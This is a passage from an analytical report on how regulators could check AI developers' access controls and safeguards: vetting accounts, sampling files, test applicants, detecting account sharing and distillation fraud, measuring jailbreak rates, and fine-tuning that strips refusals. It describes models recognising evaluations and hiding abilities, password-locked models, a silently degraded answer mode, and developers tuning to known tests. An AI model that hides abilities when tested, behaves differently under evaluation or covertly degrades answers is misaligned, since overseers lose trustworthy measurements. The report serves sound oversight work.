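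An inspector can easily recheck some of this evidence. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw, and Anthropic prefers links to public registries over screenshots. A smaller firm without such proof can offer evidence that is easier to fake: a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted document from a recent job. Applicants for the top two tiers must also attest that they run background checks and control their own devices. An inspector could confirm this only by visiting them.

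Some decisions about access depend on judgement. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that an organisation will divert the model's abilities, or that someone will force the organisation to give access. An inspector can confirm that a reviewer considered these risks, but two honest reviewers might reach different decisions on the same file.

Developers have to keep checking who is using an account, because an identity check happens only once. OpenAI requires individual members of Daybreak, its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, to register a physical security key. The key holds a credential that nobody can copy to another device, so a thief who has only the password can't log in, although the owner can still lend the key to a friend. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI also lists the internet addresses from which an approved organisation may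 send requests.

Software often signs in with an API key, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. Anthropic requires organisations in the top two tiers to turn these keys off. In the Defense tier, keys expire within seven days, and Anthropic set 15 December 2026 as the date for ending their use. But on its Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user, whatever their job. The application covers only the organisation and the person applying, so Anthropic may know little about the applicant's colleagues, who also get access.

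Contracts govern whether customers may pass access on. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* forbids customers from sharing approved credentials, or from selling the capabilities these unlock without written consent, and requires them to report suspected misuse immediately. Anthropic's approved customers may work only on their own systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service for clients. In an approved "managed service", the firm's staff use the model and the client sees only the finished work. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model. An inspector could check compliance with this last rule by buying a suspect product and trying to prompt the model through it.

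### The approved list, the live accounts and the bills

The easiest check is to compare the approved list with the live accounts that the company and its cloud partners report, as in the rewritten condition for Mythos 5. Their billing departments can also list who paid for the restricted model. A payer who isn't on the approved list needs an explanation, because it might be a parent company paying for its approved subsidiary or a reseller paying for customers who aren't on the list.

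Account numbers are better than names for this comparison, since one company may trade under several names. Anthropic requires cloud customers to link each cloud account to their application, and whoever links an account must run a command that proves they administer it. Approval does not extend to a company's other Anthropic accounts, so an inspector can't assume that one approved account covers the whole company.

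The list of live accounts should come from the system that grants access. OpenAI warns that the menu of models shown to a customer can omit a model the customer is able to use, and recommends testing access with a direct request. An inspector who asked only for approvals under the current programme would miss accounts that still have access under earlier arrangements. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first programme for Mythos, kept their access on the same terms when Anthropic introduced the new tiers, and OpenAI let some earlier access continue while it moved customers to new settings.

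Another check is to compare the tokens customers are billed for with the tokens the servers process, similar to the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari notes that the large providers already count the tokens in every request. Suppose the servers running a restricted model process 50 billion tokens in a month, approved customers pay for 48 billion, and the company documents 1.5 billion for its own testing. The company should be able to identify who used the remaining 0.5 billion. This works only if the servers' count has not been falsified and includes every server.

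Unpaid use matters when checking who has access to a model, as the reported unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview illustrates. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it could attack computer systems. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had gained access on the day of the announcement (Fortune, 2026). One of them worked for an outside contractor, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials to get in.

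Bloomberg's report relied on one person familiar with the matter, along with documents, screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access. The claim that the group did not use the model for cybersecurity has weaker support, because it came from the same unnamed person. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web reports that the company had no evidence that its core systems were affected or that the access went beyond that environment. Neither statement confirms Bloomberg's account.

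If the account is right, comparing the approved customers with the bills would probably have revealed nothing, because the contractor had a reason to have a login and contractors who test a model don't normally pay for it. The lists therefore need to include vendors, evaluators and the company's own staff, with the names of the people allowed to use each login. Even then, the login would have looked legitimate, so only evidence of who was using it could have exposed the group.

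### Reading a sample of files

Comparing lists also can't show whether an approved person deserved approval. To check that, an inspector has to read the file, repeat the registry search and perhaps telephone the employer.

Suppose a tier has 1 million accounts and 20 of the holders do not qualify. If the inspector reads n files chosen at random without repeats, each ineligible file escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/1,000,000. All 20 escape with a probability of about

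(1 − n/1,000,000)²⁰.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives n of about 139,000. The quick rule of 3/p gives 150,000, which is slightly too many because it doesn't account for the inspector never reading the same file twice. At 15 minutes a file, the work would take about 35,000 hours, 17 times the hours the NRC spent each year inspecting a two-reactor site before the recent cuts.

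Small tiers are much easier to check. An inspector could read the files of all 1,200 members of a tier in 300 hours, but the number of members is likely to grow. In June, Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5. By October, an individual with an ordinary paid subscription could apply for Defense Access and, if approved, use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also describes a separate programme that offers that model to vetted life scientists. In a large tier, the inspector should add targeted checks to the random ones, starting with the files that rest on weak evidence.

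A careful register can still miss people who do not qualify, as happened with fast-acting fentanyl in the United States. From 2012, outpatients could get the drug, which the body absorbs through the lining of the mouth or nose, only through a programme required by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The drug was meant for cancer patients who already took strong opioids around the clock, because a dose that relieves their pain can stop another person's breathing. Doctors had to pass a knowledge test and enrol, pharmacies and distributors had to enrol, and patients signed an agreement with their doctor.

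Rollman and colleagues obtained the programme's records through a freedom of information request and described them in the medical journal JAMA in 2019. Depending on the analysis, 35% to 55% of patients who received these drugs were not already tolerant of opioids. These estimates may be too high because they came from insurance claims, which can miss drugs that a patient received in hospital or bought with cash. Even at half that rate, the programme would have failed to enforce its most important condition.

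The programme checked that doctors and pharmacies had enrolled, but it relied largely on doctors' statements that their patients qualified. In December 2020, the FDA approved changes that required doctors to document the patient's tolerance with each prescription. The records that had revealed the problem came from insurers, which kept them for their own purposes. An AI regulator could use similar outside records, such as company registers, lists of certified testers, and confirmation from the clients who supposedly authorised a test.

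Medicines are in one respect harder to control than AI models that run on the developer's servers. Once a patient takes a drug home, nobody can see who swallows it or recall it, whereas the developer can still monitor the model for shared access and end access within minutes.

### Applying under cover

A regulator can also test a company's checks by sending it applicants who do not qualify. In 2007, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, set up two companies that existed only on paper and applied for licences to hold radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued one in 28 days without visiting the company. The investigators altered the licence to remove its limit on quantity and got suppliers to agree to sell them more than the original allowed. They dropped the other application, to Maryland, after state officials said they would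 visit the site.

The applications showed that the NRC had not checked whether the company was real, and that the suppliers had not compared the licence with the NRC's own record. Two applications are too few to establish an error rate.

Tobacco regulators make enough test purchases to estimate how often shops sell to minors. Under a US federal law, each state sends under-age buyers to a random sample of shops every year, without warning, and can lose grant money if more than 20% of the shops sell to them. According to federal figures, the national average fell from about 40% in 1997 to below 10% in 2013. The checks probably caused some of this fall, although attitudes to smoking and state laws also changed. The figures may also overstate how hard it is for teenagers to get cigarettes, because teenagers can choose a shop that never asks for identification or send an older friend.

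An AI regulator that sends test applicants would have to decide what kind of cheat they should imitate. To test whether reviewers apply their own criteria, it could send someone who has no security experience and applies under their real name. It could also use an applicant with a cover identity, which a government can support with genuine documents, to test whether a well-prepared liar would get access. Both tests need legal authority because the application forms require truthful answers.

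Suppose a company wrongly approves 1 unqualified applicant in 20. By the usual sampling rule, an inspector who submits 59 unqualified test applications has a 95% chance of getting at least one approved. If 400 unqualified people apply in a year, the same error rate produces the 20 ineligible accounts in the earlier example, where an inspector had to read 139,000 files to find one. Test applications take less work because the inspector already knows that every one should be rejected. However, the inspector can't use them to find people who no longer qualify or who use somebody else's login.

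OpenAI says it corrected a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts in Daybreak Blue (the lower of its two tiers), and invited their holders to apply again. It does not say how many accounts were affected, for how long, or whether any belonged to people who did not qualify, all of which a regulator would want to know.

Users have described the episode in unverified posts on OpenAI's forum. One user, in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, dates the loss of access to 19 August. Another, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, reports having had approved access for more than a month, losing it because of the fault, and then failing the new check. If this account is accurate, one of the two decisions was wrong, unless the rules or the user's circumstances had changed. The regulator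 should count wrongful refusals too, because a security researcher who can't get an account has a reason to borrow someone else's.

### Shared and resold accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax. It does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so by its account the three companies broke a restriction on who could use the model as well as one on how to use it.

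That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so most of the accounts may not have stood out. Many requests came through services that resell access. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Such networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own interface and cloud platforms, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Anthropic linked accounts to each other by looking for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repeated prompts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

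This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors' conduct, and Anthropic used it to argue for export controls. It published totals and descriptions but not the records behind them. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect answers. This makes the general pattern more credible but does not confirm Anthropic's figures.

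Anthropic also named security research programmes and accounts for education and start-ups among the routes most often exploited to create fraudulent accounts. Schemes for trusted users attract people who want to evade the rules, because approval brings better access.

Random sampling can detect fraud on this scale. If the 24,000 accounts had been hidden among 10 million, an inspector would have needed to check about 1,250 randomly chosen files for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, assuming that the file exposed the fraud. The few people in the Discord chat would have been almost impossible to find this way. To find such a small group, the company needs to screen every account automatically for signs of sharing.

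When very few accounts are ineligible, even a good screen flags mostly legitimate ones. Suppose 100 of 10 million accounts are ineligible, and a screen catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 95 ineligible accounts and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct. Investigating every flag for 15 minutes would take about 2,500 hours. If the company instead suspended every flagged account, it would cut off about 105 legitimate customers for each ineligible one.

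The screen is still very useful to an inspector. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one ineligible account, an inspector would need to check about 295,000 files drawn at random from all 10 million accounts, but only a little over 300 drawn from the flagged accounts.

A second screen could reduce the false flags. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first screen's, about 90 ineligible accounts and 10 legitimate ones would fail both. In practice, the mistakes overlap. A consultant who works from hotels may look suspicious both for logging in from many places and for using many networks. Round-the-clock use is a poor sign of account sharing now that customers leave software agents running overnight.

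The regulator can test the company's screen by having several officials share one account and seeing whether the company notices. It can also buy access from a suspected reseller, send a request containing an unusual phrase, and ask the developer which account the phrase came through. The developer can't search for the phrase if it keeps no text, as with some organisations in Anthropic's programme that are exempt from data retention, but the time and length of the request might still identify the account.

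### Customers' privacy

Many of these checks would give a government information about private customers. An application file can contain a copy of a passport, an employer's name and a redacted report on weaknesses in a client's systems. The records used to detect account sharing also show when people work and roughly where they are. TechRadar reports that some Claude users were already worried that their identity documents would be stored and used for other purposes. A journalist might reasonably avoid a service if the government can read its customer list.

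Anthropic promises not to share identity data outside the company and Persona unless a valid legal process requires it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels had no opportunity for a neutral review before complying. The court recognised an exception for a few closely regulated industries, but AI companies probably don't qualify for it today. A regulator could therefore use a subpoena that the company can challenge, or make access to specified records a condition of approval. These options mainly protect the company, so customers would need separate rules on what inspectors may copy and keep.

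Supporters of inspection can reply that most of the checks need little personal information. Test applications don't expose any real customer. Comparing lists requires account numbers and organisations' names, but private set intersection, a cryptographic method, can find the entries two lists share without revealing the rest. Exchanging hashes of the names would be less private, because anyone with the hashes could hash the names of likely customers and look for matches. An independent auditor could read the sampled files where the company or Persona keeps them and report only the number of errors, so a sample of 300 would expose 300 people's files to one auditor.

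These replies are weakest for shared use, because a company can't find it without examining everyone's activity. The company can run the screen itself and withhold names until an investigator confirms a case, but its customers are still under surveillance. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects privacy more directly than monitoring training runs does, and that the law on monitoring requests is less developed than the technology.

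The loss of privacy also depends on how many people have to prove that they qualify. Security firms that apply for a restricted model choose to hand over documents in return for more access, and they can use the ordinary model instead. But if a condition bars one class of people from a model that everyone else may use, millions of ordinary users have to identify themselves so that the company can exclude a few. A regulator should have a much stronger reason to impose that kind of condition.

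## Checking that a capability has been withheld

Keeping unapproved people away from Mythos 5 achieves little if Fable 5, which anyone can use, will do the same work for them. An inspector therefore also has to check that the public version won't do that work. This is harder than checking a list of accounts, because people can word the same request in many ways, and a model that refuses one wording may accept another.

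### Removing an ability, refusing to use it, or filtering it

A developer can keep an ability out of the weights, train the model to refuse certain requests, or put classifiers around a model that would otherwise comply.

A developer can try to keep an ability out of a model's weights by removing the relevant material from the training data, or by erasing the ability after training (unlearning). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. Up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text largely failed to restore the knowledge. Unlearning has proved much easier to reverse. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

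To check that an ability is missing, an inspector needs records of what the developer removed from the training data and a copy of the weights to retrain. If a little training brings the ability back, the developer had only hidden it. The inspector needs to do this only once, because any server whose weights have the same hash will also lack the ability. But O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a search tool might restore part of what the filter removed. Filtering also works better for knowledge than for skills. A model that writes and debugs code well has much of what it needs to find security flaws, so a developer probably can't leave out hacking without making the model worse at coding.

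Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but leaves the ability in place. Every copy of the weights carries the restriction, but fine-tuning can remove it and unusual wording can get past it. MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found none that scored as well under attack as in normal use. An inspector who asks only plain questions will therefore overestimate how reliably a model refuses.

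Classifiers work outside the model's weights, so the inspector needs records showing that they ran on every request at every endpoint, and tests of how much gets past them. Classifiers can add a lot to refusal training. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Anthropic tested an earlier set with 10,000 jailbreak prompts and found that they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This protection lasts only while the company keeps the classifiers running and up to date, because the model itself still has the capability.

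Safeguards vary widely between companies. In July, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) ran 1,500 attacks against each of four companies' flagship models. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as biology or cybersecurity. They found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one by random search cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for the other two models above $14,200. FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the study, also tests models for developers before release.

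A short test can make safeguards look stronger than they are, because even good ones may weaken under a long attack. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden restriction. When someone asked for help building advanced AI, the service made the answer worse without telling them. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After angry criticism, Anthropic changed the restriction so that Fable 5 openly refuses these requests or passes them to a weaker model, according to *Behold Mythos!* A silent restriction is very hard to check because there are no refusals to count, and the model may give a bad answer even when no restriction applies.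 An inspector would have to give Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same tasks many times and compare their scores.

### Fable 5 before and after the June order

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic withholds the difference in capability between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

An inspector can check whether cybersecurity skills have been withheld from Fable 5 by giving it, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 the same test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8. If independent testers got the same results, that would be good evidence that the classifiers catch open requests for help, but not that they catch the disguised requests an attacker would make.

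The Amazon researchers whose report led to the export-control order got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were among the models that found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration.

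This reply bears on how dangerous the failure was, but whether it was a breach depends on the condition. Amazon would have found a breach if the condition had required Fable 5 to block searches for vulnerabilities, but not if it had required only that Fable 5 give attackers nothing beyond what other models offer, provided Anthropic's tests were sound. Anthropic did not say how many attempts the weaker models needed or how much its prompts gave away, and a model's task is easier when someone points it to code with a known flaw. A regulator with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison fairly quickly.

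Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic has not said how many tests the figure is based on, and the figure covers only one technique.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributes the verdict to Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement does not claim this. The verdict also helps little in judging the repair, because it applies equally to the old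 safeguards, which Amazon had already got past.

Before the repair, Anthropic had already made its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block, larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The new classifier flags harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained within days of the model's return. An inspector should measure wrongful blocks as well as misses, because a classifier that blocked everything would pass any test that counted only harmful answers.

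| Claim about Fable 5 | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Amazon researchers got past some safeguards | Amazon's report, which Anthropic accepts |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic alone |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic alone |
| CAISI found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic, describing CAISI's view |
| The new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests | Anthropic, and complaints from users |
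| 1,500 attacks in July produced no universal jailbreak | Timm and colleagues, independently of Anthropic |

### What a run of clean tests can prove

The sampling rule also limits what an inspector can conclude from a test that finds no failures. If the safeguards stop all 300 forbidden requests in a test, the inspector can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. One failure in the 300 would raise this upper bound to about 1.6%.

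| Tests without a failure | Failure rate that the result rules out | Successes in 1 million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% or more | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% or more | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% or more | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) or more | 10 |

Anthropic deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, so a million attempts at misuse is plausible. At ten cents a request, 300,000 tests would cost $30,000, which a regulator could easily afford, but writing that many tests is harder. A computer can reword 300 requests a thousand times each, but if the classifier handles all versions of a request alike, the inspector learns little more than from 300 tests.

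Testers also have to mark the answers. An automatic marker with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 300 answers in 300,000 tests, and experts would have to read all of those.

An attacker can get past a safeguard by trying many times. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts therefore needs a second measure to back it up, such as a rule that suspends an account after several blocked requests. This is one reason to check the company's account monitoring together with its classifiers.

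These limits apply only to the kinds of request that the inspector tested. Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They ran 1,000 random combinations against Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. If every combination was equally likely to be drawn, this result implies that fewer than 0.3% of them are universal jailbreaks. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so there could still be hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks, or none.

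The study left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are often more powerful. Its definition of "universal" also excludes a technique that works on 70% of requests. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a clean result, to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and also worked on the leaderboard. The findings are compatible because attackers can try techniques outside any given list and need only one that works.

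### How much failure a condition should allow

It is better for a condition to state in advance how many failures are tolerable and how serious they may be than to forbid all failures, because no safeguard is likely to stop every jailbreak. If the condition were that Fable 5 must never help with a cyberattack, the company would be in breach as soon as anyone found one answer that did. The regulator would then have to either punish a failure that nobody could have prevented or ignore it and show companies that the condition won't be enforced.

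Before counting failures, the regulator has to list the requests that the model should block. Anthropic published such a list for Fable 5 in July and divided it into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block all "prohibited uses", such as ransomware. They should also block "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits, which professional testers do legitimately. They should not block "benign" work such as debugging. "Low-risk dual use" falls in between and includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects many of these requests to get through but still blocks a large fraction. An inspector can count failures in the other three categories, but in this one neither a block nor an answer is clearly wrong.

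Suppose the condition is that no more than 1 prohibited request in 200 may get a harmful answer. An inspector could send 600 prohibited requests and require no harmful answers, which would give 95% confidence that the company meets the limit. But a company with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a fifth of the limit, would fail this test about 45% of the time. If the inspector sent 2,100 requests and allowed up to five harmful answers, a company at the limit would still pass only about 5% of the time, while the better company would fail only about 2% of the time. The extra 1,500 requests would cost $150.

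A failure rate gives every harmful answer the same weight, so a regulator also needs a measure of severity. On 30 June, Anthropic proposed a scale that scores each jailbreak on capability gain (how much more an attacker can do with it than with existing tools, including weaker AI models), breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability.

Anthropic's July draft turns the total into one of five levels, from "informational" (0) to "critical" (4), with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example when no quick fix exists, but may not lower it.

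A jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it, because other tools gain the same capability. Anthropic illustrates the draft with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

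This moving baseline is a reasonable measure of added danger, but it makes a condition less stable. If one company released a powerful model with weak safeguards, every other company's jailbreaks would score lower, and the conditions on those companies would loosen without the regulator's agreement. The regulator could prevent this by naming the comparison models in a dated schedule. It should also run the comparison itself. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique gave an attacker no capability gain, so it would have scored zero on a scale Anthropic proposed in the same announcement. That doesn't make the scale wrong, but Anthropic's own tests would have decided the score.

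In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a later version, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores four similar criteria from zero to three, groups them into severity and likelihood, and combines these into a rating from low to critical. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime, so a regulator could not yet have written it into a condition.

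Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but object that developers grade the jailbreaks in their own models. A developer that advertises its models' resistance to attack has a reason to understate the severity of jailbreaks. They want developers to publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert, and eventually they want an outside clearing house to receive and grade all reports. They add that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. A condition that sets deadlines by severity would have little effect at such a company unless it also required the company to accept reports and send copies to the regulator.

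Resilient Cyber bases a warning on CVSS, a scale that has long rated software security flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how much depends on the affected system, and the US cybersecurity agency has stopped using them to set federal repair deadlines. Similarly, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot matters much less than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers. This is a fair criticism of using the score to set priorities for everyone, but it is less of a problem for a condition on one model, where the regulator mainly needs a trigger that both sides understand in advance.

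The trigger still needs careful wording. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the version that followed in September. That statement would be true even if Anthropic had found several high-severity jailbreaks, which are one level below critical.

### Testing again when the classifier changes

A test result applies to the version of the classifier the inspector tested, and Anthropic changes its classifiers often. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related handoffs to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. It also says Anthropic verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and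 dual-use research, but gives no rate.

This change benefited users who wanted help with a blood test. But a developer that loosens a classifier to allow more harmless requests may also let through some harmful ones, unless the classifier has become better at telling the two apart. Anthropic says its classifier has, but an inspector would have to test the new version to confirm this, because the June results are from the old one.

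The inspector should run the same requests through both versions and look at the ones they treat differently. Suppose that, out of 3,000 forbidden requests, the old version misses 6 and the new one misses 15. If both miss the same 5, the new version has started to miss 10 and stopped missing 1. If the two versions were equally good, the chance that at least 10 of these 11 changes would be for the worse is less than 1%. The inspector therefore has strong evidence of a decline, and only 11 requests to study in detail. If the company has kept its traffic, the inspector can also replay real requests through both versions and read a sample of those that only the old one blocked.

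The fallback model needs testing too. At launch, Fable 5 sent flagged biology requests to Opus 4.8, but by August it sent them to Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5. But if Opus 5 is more capable in biology than Opus 4.8, users whose requests are flagged get more help than before, even if the classifier catches the same requests.

An update can change what a company withholds. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer wrongful blocks, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Some of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 in June would therefore be allowed in Fable 5.1, but an inspector using an old test set would record those answers as failures. If the original condition had required Anthropic to withhold vulnerability finding, Anthropic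 would have needed the regulator's consent for the change, however sensible it was.

A regulator can't run 300,000 tests for every small update, but it could automatically rerun about 3,000 on each endpoint whenever the company reports a change. This would cost about $300 per endpoint. The regulator could run a larger test when the results change or the company changes the list of blocked uses.

### Keeping the tests secret

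A developer that knows the test questions can train its classifier to block them without making it better at blocking anything else. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers tend to fix the failures they can see. A regulator therefore needs questions that the company has not seen. It could follow the example of Scale AI, which published 500 of the more than 1,010 hostile prompts in *Fortress*, a test set covering subjects such as weapons and terrorism, and kept the rest private. Scale AI also paired each hostile prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject, so the test also measures wrongful refusals.

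Test questions become less secret with use, because every question the inspector sends arrives on the company's servers. The regulator should retire questions after a few uses and add fresh ones. Comparing results on used and fresh questions also shows whether the company has adapted its safeguards to the questions it has seen. Suppose the inspector sends 300 used questions and 300 fresh ones of the same difficulty, and the safeguards fail on nine of the fresh ones and none of the used ones. If the company had not adapted its safeguards, all nine failures would fall among the fresh questions only about once in 500 times.

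The inspector could also test a copy of the served model on a sealed machine inside the company's data centre, where the company can't read the questions. This keeps the questions secret for longer, but the inspector must confirm that the copy has the same weights, classifiers and settings as the service customers use. The inspector could do this through attestation, or by sending a few of the questions through ordinary accounts and comparing the results.

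Test questions can themselves be dangerous. A good test of biological safeguards reveals what an expert would need to know to build a weapon, and if the safeguards fail, the model's answers supply part of that knowledge. The regulator should limit who can read the questions and answers. It also needs legal authority to run the tests because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, trying to obtain harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. Without that authority, the company could ban the inspector's accounts partway through testing.

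### When the model or the company recognises a test

Secret questions can still look like test questions. If the company can spot them, it can apply stricter filters to the inspector than to everyone else, much as Volkswagen's cars ran their full emissions controls only in the laboratory. Even if the company is honest, the model itself may recognise the test.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test and real conversations and asked which were which. Shown one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones may well do better. The study measured only whether models can recognise tests, and a model that recognises one won't necessarily behave differently.

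If a model does behave differently during testing, how much this weakens the check depends on how the developer withheld the ability. The problem is worst for a claim that the model lacks the ability, because the evidence is that the model fails certain tasks, and a model that fails on purpose gets the same score as one that can't do them. Retraining a copy of the model helps distinguish the two. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few good examples was often enough to reveal it. A model that had never learned the skill would usually need far more examples. The researchers built these models to hide their abilities in a known way, so the method might work less well on a model that resisted the retraining.

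A model trained to refuse might do so more reliably when it detects a test than it does with customers, and the inspector would then underestimate the failure rate. A separate classifier is less likely to change its behaviour deliberately, since it is a small system that only sorts requests. But if its developer trained it on requests that look like tests, it may catch a request in a test and miss the same request inside a long, untidy conversation about someone's code.

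An inspector can look for all these effects by writing two versions of each test. One is short and obvious, like a benchmark question. The other makes the same request from an ordinary account, in a realistic session with files, earlier messages and spelling mistakes. If the safeguards stop 299 of 300 obvious requests but only 280 of 300 realistic ones, the inspector should use the failure rate for the realistic requests, which is nearly 7%. The model may respond differently to requests that look like tests, or the classifier may work less well on long sessions. In both cases, the realistic tests are the better guide to what customers can get.

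## Checking that fine-tuning and other routes are closed

The tests of Fable 5's safeguards apply only to customers who use the model the inspector tested. A customer who fine-tunes it is using a different model, which no inspector has tested.

To fine-tune a model on a commercial service, the customer uploads a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the customer wants. The provider's software then adjusts the model's weights to bring its answers closer to those in the file, which is how Google Cloud describes the process for its Gemini models. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer instead supplies a way of scoring answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The customer can send requests to the resulting private version of the model but normally doesn't receive its weights. Most companies use fine-tuning for routine work, such as sorting documents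 or summarising them in a house style.

The same process can train a model to stop refusing. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, but Che and colleagues easily reversed unlearning in 2025, which suggests that safeguards can still be trained away.

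A regulator has a reason to forbid fine-tuning even where the main safeguard is a classifier. Fable 5's classifiers would still check every answer from a fine-tuned version, but a customer might train the model to phrase its answers in a way the classifiers don't recognise.

### Where customers can fine-tune a model

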